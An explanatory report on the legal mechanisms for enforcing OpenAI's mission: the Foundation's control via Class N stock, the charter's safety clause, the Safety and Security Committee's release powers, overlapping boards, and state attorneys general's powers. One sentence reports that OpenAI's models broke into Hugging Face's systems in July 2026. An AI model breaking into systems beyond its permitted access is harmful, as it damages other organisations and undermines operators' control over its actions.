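# Who can enforce OpenAI's mission against its for-profit company

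## OpenAI's two entities and what a breach of mission would be

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, consists of two legal entities. The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation") is a charity organized as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. OpenAI Group PBC ("the company") is a Delaware for-profit corporation that builds AI models and sells access to them. The Foundation controls the company, and the two share a stated mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people.

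A mission like this constrains a business only if somebody can go to court when the business departs from it. Who could do that at OpenAI depends on the wrong alleged, because "breach of mission" is not itself a legal wrong. It could mean at least five different wrongs, committed by different people against different parties, and someone who can sue over one often can't sue over another.

### The structure since October 2025

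OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, because donations could not pay for the research it wanted to do. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, the duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier (2025), *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new for-profit that the nonprofit would not control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit in control. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in California's Memorandum of Understanding and Delaware's Statement of No Objection ("the 2025 agreements").

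The company is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the business affects, and a specific public benefit. A PBC states that benefit in its charter, or certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The company's public benefit is the mission.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity on the day the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's share of the equity has probably fallen since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who campaigned against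 the restructuring, estimated it at 22.3% after a funding round in March 2026, assuming that all the money bought new shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which put its equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

Control of the company depends on its Class N stock, not on these percentages. Only the Foundation holds this stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole equity stake and still choose the board. Fortune (2026) mistook equity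 for control when it reported that the Foundation "ceded 74% control". Outside stockholders have a limited power to vote directors out, but they cannot appoint them.

The two boards have nearly the same members. As of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors (the "dual directors"), including the chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The tenth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures from the company, up to halting the release of a model.

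### The legal vocabulary

A fiduciary duty is a duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) illustrates it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a famous New York case about two men who ran a property venture together. The landlord offered one of them a new and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling his partner. The court held that he had breached his duty and should have let his partner share in the deal. Directors of a business corporation owe such duties to the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity owe them to the charity and its purpose.

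OpenAI also publishes a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from the company's corporate charter. In it, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can bind anyone. The OpenAI Charter's best-known promise is to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there.

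Standing is a person's legal right to bring a particular claim. Even if a director flagrantly breaches a duty, almost nobody may have standing to sue over it.

When directors wrong their own corporation, the corporation is the natural plaintiff, but those same directors decide whether it sues. A derivative suit gets around this by letting a stockholder sue on the corporation's behalf. Any damages normally go to the corporation, not the stockholder.

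Charities have no stockholders. A charitable trust is property held for a public purpose, not for an owner, and the law has long made the state responsible for policing it. The Foundation is a corporation, but its position is similar. Its 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its purpose, and under California law the attorney general supervises nonprofits of this type along with charitable trusts. Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to have the money used as they expected. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries. In this case they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

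### Five different wrongs

The mission describes a very general outcome. It does not commit OpenAI to building AGI at all, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* stresses, and it sets no test for when humanity has benefited. OpenAI has also changed the mission statement six times across nine years of the nonprofit's tax forms, by Fortune's count, and the last change removed every reference to safety. Legally, the tax forms matter less than the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) defines the mission by the certificate's text. Because the mission is so vague, a court would probably ask whether a particular person broke a particular duty, rather than simply whether OpenAI has served the mission.

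On most questions, the company's directors must balance the three interests set out in section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law, as every PBC board must. A board that never considered the mission would fail this requirement, but one that considered it and gave it little weight might well pass, because the statute sets no weights. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn investors that directors could give profit a third of the total weight, or a fifth. The statute's wording equally allows a board to give the mission only a fifth. Delaware's courts have not yet defined a proper balance.

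The safety clause in the company's charter sets a stricter rule for safety and security issues, allowing directors to consider only the mission. A board that decided a safety question on financial grounds would breach the clause, even if the same decision would otherwise have counted as a fair balance of interests.

Unlike the company's directors, the Foundation's directors have no stockholders whose interests they must balance. Under the California memorandum, they owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the Foundation's public beneficiaries, and they can fail in those duties by doing nothing. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation's board left in place company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

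The California memorandum called for a contract between the two entities that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It also called for a Support and Services Agreement, under which the company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Neither contract is public, so an outsider would struggle even to identify a breach.

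Finally, OpenAI could break the 2025 agreements themselves. The Foundation is a party to the California memorandum, under its old name of OpenAI, Inc., but the company is not. Many of the commitments are procedural, such as publishing an annual report on progress towards the mission, or giving the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes. OpenAI could therefore break the agreement without harming the mission, for example by publishing its report late.

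It is harder to say whether a breach of the certificate would also breach the memorandum. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum says that the company's certificate "contains a provision" with the safety rule in it, and it does. If the board ignored that provision in a single decision, it would breach the certificate, but OpenAI could argue that it had not breached the memorandum. Not For Private Gain reads the commitment more broadly. Its September 2026 review accepted that the provision exists but rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point because of safety incidents during the year.

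| Wrong | Who owes the duty | To whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing the balancing requirement | The company's directors | The company and its stockholders | Delaware's PBC statute |
| Breaching the safety clause | The company's directors | The company and its stockholders, including the Foundation | The company's certificate of incorporation |
| Failing the charity | The Foundation's directors | The Foundation, the mission and the public beneficiaries | Delaware nonprofit law and the Foundation's certificate of incorporation |
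| Breaking a contract between the entities | Whichever entity made the promise, usually the company | The other entity | The SSC approval contract and the Support and Services Agreement |
| Breaking the 2025 agreements | The Foundation, which must also see that the company complies | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The Memorandum of Understanding and the Statement of No Objection |

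Who can sue depends largely on whom the duty is owed to, which the "to whom" column shows. If the company's board never discussed the mission when setting prices, a stockholder with a large enough holding could bring a derivative suit over the balancing requirement. California's attorney general could not, because the office holds no stock. It would have to go through the Foundation and ask why its directors kept such a board in place.

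If the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the charity, the attorney general can act. Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of the company, has no evident claim, because the directors do not owe that duty to the company's investors. If the company breaks a contract with the Foundation, the Foundation can sue, but only if its board decides to. Based on the board's membership in September 2026, nine of the ten people voting would also be directors of the company.

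Directors who sit on both boards have two sets of duties, which can conflict. When deciding whether to raise the price of ChatGPT, for example, they must balance revenue, users and the mission as directors of the company. But when they judge, as directors of the Foundation, whether the company's board is doing its job, they must consider only the mission. On safety questions the two duties coincide, at least on paper, because the safety clause also requires the company's directors to disregard stockholders' interests.

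### What the safety clause covers

The clause is in Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation, which Fried and Reiter quote at length. The board "must solely consider the Mission" when it deals with "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and the clause explicitly bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The directors do this "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three PBC factors. Presumably the drafters added those words to reconcile the clause with a statute that requires balancing. On this reading, the company has balanced the factors on safety in advance and given the mission all the weight.

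Under a further sentence, directors who follow the clause meet their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers are liable for complying with it or helping others comply. An investor who lost money because the board delayed a model for safety reasons would therefore have very little to sue over. A director who let revenue decide a safety question would not have this protection, but someone would still have to sue. Apart from the Foundation, the stockholders to whom directors owe this duty are the people whose financial interests the clause excludes, and they may welcome the breach.

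The wording also leaves directors a good deal of room, because it restricts only what they may consider. A board could think solely about the mission and still conclude that humanity is better off having the model now. It could also argue that money bears on the mission, because revenue pays for safety research or because the Foundation's grants depend on the share price. OpenAI describes its structure as one in which the mission and commercial success "advance together", and directors who believe this will seldom see a conflict. The clause does stop directors from treating stockholders' returns as an end in themselves, but a court would have to decide whether they may consider the same money as a means of serving the mission.

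The rule covers only "safety and security issues", and ordinary balancing applies to everything else. That includes pricing and, it seems, lobbying. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could easily conflict. A campaign against an AI safety bill would be a borderline case, since its subject is safety even if it concerns no particular OpenAI system. On any natural reading, the clause covers decisions on testing a model, guarding it against theft or releasing it.

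Many decisions fall between safety and business, and nobody has publicly set out how to classify them. Bracy notes that the certificate leaves "safety and security decisions" undefined. The 2025 agreements clarify the phrase slightly by including all actions and decisions of SSC members acting in that role. Fried and Reiter expect the phrase to apply widely because many AI projects are likely to involve safety issues. Not For Private Gain is less confident because OpenAI has not disclosed how it interprets the phrase. The group has asked, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The uncertainty favours the company's board, which in practice will be the first to decide whether a question is about safety or business.

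### A release against advice

This report uses a hypothetical case, the release example, to compare the parties who might sue. The company has finished training a new model, and its safety staff advise a delay for further testing. A competitor is about to launch. The company's directors know of the advice but release the model on schedule because they want the revenue. The SSC reviewed the release beforehand and did not object. The model has injured nobody so far, so no user has an ordinary claim for damages.

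The analysis starts with the safety clause, because releasing a model is a safety issue and on these facts the directors decided it for financial reasons. A plaintiff in a real case would have to prove that motive, probably despite board minutes full of references to the mission. If a court were to treat the release as a purely commercial matter, the balancing requirement would apply, and it allows directors to consider revenue.

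If the SSC had ordered a halt and the company had released the model anyway, the company would have overridden the Foundation's right of approval, and the Foundation would have a clear contract claim. The SSC did not object, so the Foundation has no such claim unless the company hid the staff's warning from the committee. The remaining question is whether the Foundation's own directors failed the charity by letting the release pass. Going by the SSC's September 2026 membership, every member except Kolter also sat on the board that approved the release.

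## The OpenAI Foundation as controlling stockholder

The Foundation has more ways to hold the company to the mission than any other party. It can halt a model's release, veto changes to the company's structure, demand staff and research, replace the company's directors, and sue. It can take most of these steps without going to court or proving that anyone broke a rule. But the Foundation's board or the SSC must decide to act, and most of the people who would decide also sit on the company's board.

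### Powers that need no court

The SSC's authority to require safety measures or halt a release is the least drastic power and the closest to the company's everyday decisions. Under paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee can use this authority even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

That wording matters because the company writes the thresholds itself, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Under this policy, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the check on a bad decision is the SSC, which oversees that choice.

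The SSC had a similar power before the restructuring. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The memorandum ties the SSC's contractual right of approval to that earlier practice, and its wider authority to a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI has not published the resolution, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the committee's authority extends.

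The SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives whatever that board receives on safety and security. This covers warnings that reach the board. If a warning stopped with management, the SSC might not know about it and so could not act on it.

The Foundation's consent rights, in paragraph 7 of the memorandum, are vetoes over changes to the company's structure. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

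- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission and the safety clause;
- sell material assets or enter a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers a merger or sale of the whole company;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock;
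- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These vetoes let the Foundation stop the company from rewriting its rules, but the company needs no consent under paragraph 7 for ordinary decisions made under those rules, such as releasing a model, raising a price or lobbying against a bill. The vetoes may matter most when the company lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish any approval it gives as part of the listing. The vetoes last only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give that stock up.

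Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation the final say on staff and resources, which is more a way to get information than a sanction. The Foundation could ask for engineers to examine a model on the SSC's behalf, or for full-time staff to follow the company's safety testing. The company cannot end the Support and Services Agreement without the Foundation's written consent. However, borrowed staff would be checking their own employer's work, and any access to advanced research must preserve the value of the intellectual property.

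The strongest of these powers is the power to remove the company's directors. OpenAI says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time". The Foundation needs only a vote of its own board and does not have to show misconduct. A new company board could withdraw a model, replace the chief executive, or have the company sue its former directors.

The nonprofit's board did something comparable under the old structure in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. It took him back within five days, after nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo is still on the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last because the business depended on employees who opposed it. A Foundation board that replaced the company's directors today would face the same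 problem.

### Suits the Foundation could bring

If the company defied the Foundation, for example by releasing a model against the SSC's orders, the Foundation would have to go to court. It could sue over the SSC's right of approval and ask for an order making the company comply. This would be a simpler case than a suit over the safety clause, because the Foundation would have to prove that the company broke a promise, but not that the directors had a bad motive or that the mission suffered.

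The Foundation could also bring a derivative suit against the company's directors. Delaware generally requires stockholders to hold at least 2% of a PBC's stock to sue over the balancing requirement. The Foundation's stake is well above that, even at the later estimate of 22.3%.

The Foundation seems to have little reason to bring a derivative suit, because it can appoint new directors who are willing to sue. Those directors could bring the same claim in the company's name, which would avoid any question about a stockholder's standing. Ordinary stockholders need derivative suits because they lack this power.

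### The people who would decide

The Foundation's board grew twice in 2026. In July David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both the Foundation's board and the company's. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) said they added "Wall Street pedigree". On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. Like Kolter, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

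That made 11 directors, nine of whom also made up the company's board in October 2026. The business ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, except for Altman's job and Christiano's past employment.

| Foundation director | Votes on the company's board? | Ties to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Yes | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
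| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive of the company; invests in its partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Leads BNY, an OpenAI customer |
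| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter (chair of the SSC) | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | Worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, reports another tie. Altman and D'Angelo both hold equity in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract about two months after signing the memorandum.

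If all 11 directors vote, a motion needs six votes to pass, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four dual directors. Those four would be removing themselves if they voted to replace the company's whole board, and making themselves defendants if they voted to sue the directors. Even a contract suit would require them to conclude that a company they direct had broken an agreement with a charity they also direct.

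Stepping aside would not solve this. Under Delaware's default rules, a board acts by a majority of the directors present, so attending and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If the nine stayed away, the remaining two would not make a quorum.

The memorandum required "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. OpenAI had described this as a second Foundation director who would "transition" off the company's board. Instead it recruited Christiano. Whether he counts as "current" depends on whether the word refers to the date of the agreement or the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment satisfied the memorandum, but concludes that on nonprofit control OpenAI met the minimum requirements and "not the intent".

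Before July 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and now nine of 11 do. If one of the ten directors in place that summer had given up a seat at the company, the figure would have been eight of ten, only a slightly smaller share. Only a much larger change would have given the Foundation-only directors a majority.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards routinely see the company's plans and accounts, whereas a wholly separate board would depend on what the company told it. That access helps them notice a breach, although their position makes it hard for them to act on one.

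### Independent counsel and special committees

The 2025 agreements address this conflict mainly through training. Every year the dual directors must attend a session on the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the session, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors when they should act against the company.

Independent lawyers would be more useful, because they could tell the Foundation's board when the Foundation's interests diverge from the company's and which directors should not take part in a decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. In October 2025, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, part of OpenAI's for-profit business, signed the California memorandum for the Foundation. That caused no difficulty while their interests aligned,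 but the same lawyers could not properly represent both entities in a dispute between them. Even independent lawyers, however, would take instructions from a board with nine dual directors.

A special committee could act without a vote of the full board. The board gives such a committee its power over a particular question, and the members are directors with no personal stake in it. Companies often use one when a controlling stockholder wants to buy out the other stockholders. Delaware law allows a committee of one director, so Kolter and Christiano would be enough. With the right mandate, they could hire lawyers, investigate, and decide whether to sue or remove directors without four more votes.

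The full board would have to create the committee. Dual directors might find it easier to hand over a decision than to vote against themselves, particularly if the attorneys general were watching. The board could also set up the committee before any dispute arose, when nobody had a reason to resist, but there is no public sign that it has. The board could also dissolve the committee unless the Foundation's governing documents protected it.

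Delaware courts check whether a committee is independent. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), two Stanford professors on a special committee recommended dropping a suit against fellow directors. The judge rejected the recommendation because several defendants had close ties to Stanford. A stockholder brought that suit, but the Foundation has no stockholders, so if its committee decided against acting, an attorney general would be the most likely person to challenge the decision.

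### The stake and the warrant

Any action that hurt the company would also reduce the Foundation's own wealth. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $190 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $852 billion. If a delayed release cut that valuation by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper. That is nearly twice the minimum of $1 billion that it planned in March to spend over the following year.

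None of this money belongs to the directors personally, but as trustees of a charity they can sincerely believe that a richer Foundation will do more good. This may make the incentive harder to resist than a bribe, because a director who knew they would gain personally might step aside, while one thinking of medical research grants probably would not.

The warrant adds a different incentive because it rewards risk as well as growth. It pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold, and above that level the number of shares grows with the price. The company might, for instance, have to choose between a strategy that is certain to raise the share price eightfold and one that has an even chance of raising it sixteenfold or reducing it to zero. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under both, but the warrant could pay only under the second.

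Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if the company reached a valuation of $5 trillion, ten times its value at the restructuring. Slashdot describes a tax filing that includes rights to $26.8 billion in shares. These rights are presumably the warrant, which would then have made up about a sixth of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

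Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, and that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The group treats the 15-year term as a deadline for the tenfold rise, but OpenAI's description suggests that the share price at the end of the term determines the payment. If so, launching a model a month early would add little to the warrant's value unless it also improved the company's position in 2040. This weakens the objection about speed, but the one about risk remains. But a serious accident could also destroy much of the value of the Foundation's ordinary shares, which gives it a financial reason for caution.

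The Foundation's financial stake probably discourages it from filing a lawsuit or purging the board more than from seeking a short delay. A delay of a few weeks may cost the company little, but a public fight between the Foundation and the company, especially close to a stock market listing, could cost both a great deal.

### How the Foundation has used its powers

The best evidence that the Foundation uses any of its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its leaders. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said that the SSC's requests for information before its final review had also led to a delay on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback.

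This sworn testimony shows that the SSC does more than approve whatever the company sends it. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, and the delays may have come before the restructuring. Kolter spoke of requesting a delay, whereas the memorandum lets the SSC require one. The company agreed each time, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

Taylor's testimony in the same trial pointed the other way. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was only about research, which the Foundation is not set up to do. But Taylor chairs both boards and would normally preside over any vote to act against the company. Not For Private Gain considered it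 significant that his description left out the oversight role that the 2025 agreements give the Foundation.

The Foundation's hiring fits Taylor's description. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, to run its AI resilience programme and Jacob Trefethen to run its life sciences work. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Its grantmaking has grown from about $41 million in 2025 to $1 billion in commitments over eight months of 2026, according to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site.

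The SSC therefore seems to rely on part-time directors to supervise a company with thousands of employees. Christiano has expertise that is rare for a director, having led alignment research at OpenAI and evaluated advanced models for the US government, but he cannot substitute for a staff. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. As of September, it was not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that came before the break-in.

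There is no public sign that the Foundation has used its stronger powers by removing a director of the company, refusing a consent under paragraph 7 or suing over a contract. It may have had no occasion to. The restructuring was barely a year old, and a veto can work without being used if the company avoids proposals it expects the Foundation to reject.

### Whether the control is real

Critics argue that the Foundation's control is mostly nominal. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain's letters, told Obsolete that the nearly identical boards of the Foundation and the company significantly undermine the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company.

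The group also suggests that the Class N stock could protect the company's directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft, whether or not it holds those directors to the mission. Investors cannot easily remove a board that appoints itself. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

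Todor Markov, another former employee, replied that the Foundation's directors still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission after taking a second seat, which partly makes up for the overlap. This is true, but it would usually take an attorney general to enforce the duty. Markov's reply is a good reason to think that dual directors can get into trouble for doing nothing, but a weaker reason to expect them to act unprompted.

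The SSC's record is a better answer to the critics. The committee, made up mostly of dual directors, delayed the company's models at least twice, and the company complied. Christiano's appointment also makes it harder to dismiss the committee as a formality. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He and Kolter can be outvoted on the full board, but they can press for information, record their dissent and take their concerns to the attorneys general.

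The Foundation's control therefore looks real where the SSC can use it quietly, by asking for more tests or a few more weeks, but much weaker where the dual directors would have to remove or sue themselves. The critics are probably right about the powers to remove and sue directors, unless the Foundation's board gives those powers to people who do not also direct the company.

### The Foundation in the release example

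In September 2026, OpenAI faced a decision like the one in the release example, and it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI credited its researchers, and any part the SSC played is not public. The case shows that safety staff can sometimes persuade the company themselves, which leaves the Foundation with nothing to enforce.

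In the release example, the SSC allows the release over the staff's objections. The committee could later order tighter limits on what the model will do or who can use it, because its power to require mitigation measures is not expressly confined to the period before release. It is less clear whether the committee could make the company withdraw the model, because the memorandum refers to "halting the release". The consent rights would not help, since releasing a model does not change the company's structure.

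The Foundation's most useful first step would be to find out what the SSC knew. It could use its right to staff and resources to investigate the safety team's advice and who received it. Evidence that the company had hidden the warning would support a contract claim. If the SSC had seen the warning and accepted the risk, the company's directors would cite that in their defence.

The Foundation would also have little to claim in damages in a derivative suit, even if the directors breached the safety clause. Damages in such a suit compensate the company for its losses, and so far the release has made it money. The Foundation could still ask for a ruling that the directors broke the clause, or for an order about future releases.

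Replacing the directors would avoid both problems, because the Foundation would not need to prove a breach or a loss. It would still need six votes, at least four of them from directors who had approved the release. A special committee would have a similar problem, because its obvious members, Kolter and Christiano, sit on the SSC and would have to judge a release to which their own committee had not objected. A new director with no part in the decision would be a better choice, but the same board would have to vote to appoint one.

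## The powers of the California and Delaware attorneys general

If the Foundation's directors refuse to act against a company that most of them also direct, an attorney general can take them to court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, not ordinary businesses, so they exercise most of their power over the company through the Foundation. They have a strong case if the Foundation breaks a definite rule or gives its property away, but a much weaker one if its directors make a poor judgment about safety.

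### Why the state speaks for all of humanity

The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who cheats them. A charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing part of the public, and none of them can prove that the charity would have helped them in particular, so US law has the attorney general act for them under a doctrine called *parens patriae*. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody traces the doctrine to the English view of the sovereign as father of the country. A charity's founders and board decide who its beneficiaries are. OpenAI's founders chose all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by a state with fewer than a million voters, is the legal representative of everyone in the world.

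In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that only the state's attorney general may sue to enforce a charitable trust. Howard Hughes founded the institute in 1953 and controlled it as its sole trustee until he died in 1976 without naming a successor. A committee dominated by two of his associates took over, and in 1978 it amended the charter to abolish the trustee's office. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued. The court dismissed the administrator from the case, even though he represented the founder. The judge reasoned that if every possible beneficiary could sue, charities would face constant vexatious litigation.

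The attorney general continued without him and, in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), asked the court to declare the charter amendments invalid. The court appointed eight new trustees, who sold the institute's main asset, the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, to General Motors in 1985. The case is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants Delaware to supervise OpenAI, because the state's suit changed who ran a charity and, through them, what happened to the business it owned. But Hughes had left his office vacant, and a judge can fill a vacancy much more easily than overrule a sitting board.

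Private parties cannot settle such questions among themselves either. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the attorney general should normally be a party to any suit over how a charitable trust is run.

### Where each state's power comes from

Delaware's attorney general acts under the common law, the rules courts have built up through their decisions, and so needs neither a statute nor OpenAI's agreement. In the main case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the attorney general complained that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that Delaware law still puts the burden on that official.

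State intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to a Delaware spokesman quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help her staff review OpenAI's restructuring.

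The California attorney general's power comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The Act covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and the Foundation does both. It lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes (Government Code section 12588). The office can demand records and testimony from outsiders as well as from the charity, so it could demand the company's files before suing anyone.

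California's power over a Delaware charity is less certain. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a corporation and its directors. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to intervene at OpenAI, arguing that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) did not address that argument or those about the scope of Bonta's authority and which state's law applied. OpenAI's lawyers saw no point in doing so while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

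The California Attorney General's memorandum, which the Foundation signed five months later, narrowed the dispute. In it, the Foundation accepted a description of itself as a nonprofit that is covered by the Act and holds charitable assets in California. But under paragraph 5, Delaware law governs the directors' duties, so a judge in San Francisco would probably apply the same standards to their conduct as a judge in Delaware.

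### What a court could order

An attorney general who proves a breach of duty can ask for several remedies:

- An injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A court could forbid the Foundation to give up its Class N stock, for instance, or order it to enforce a contract.
- The removal of directors. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote that courts have "the power and the duty to remove a faithless fiduciary" from a charity, particularly if the people who elect that person are close associates. The Foundation fits this description, since its directors choose one another.
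- The recovery of assets from people who should not have received them, or compensation from the directors who let them go.
- An accounting, in which the directors must explain what the charity owned and what became of it.

The last two remedies suit disputes about money better than disputes about safety. In its response to the petition, OpenAI pointed out that the cases the petitioners cited involved fraudulent telemarketers and a nonprofit that allegedly gave its property to its own members for nothing. Its lawyers argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had transferred assets in 2019 at an independently assessed price and still held the proceeds for charity. Whether or not that price was fair, a reckless release takes no property from the Foundation, so there would be nothing to recover.

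### Reaching the company through the Foundation

An attorney general who wanted to change the company's conduct would normally have to go through these steps:

1. The attorney general gathers evidence that the company is departing from the mission and that the Foundation's directors know it, or ought to.
2. The attorney general sues those directors for failing the charity by leaving their powers unused.
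3. A court finds a breach and orders a remedy, such as a new safety review or the replacement of some directors.
4. The Foundation, acting under the order or under its new directors, halts a release or replaces members of the company's board.
5. If the company resists, the Foundation sues to enforce its rights.

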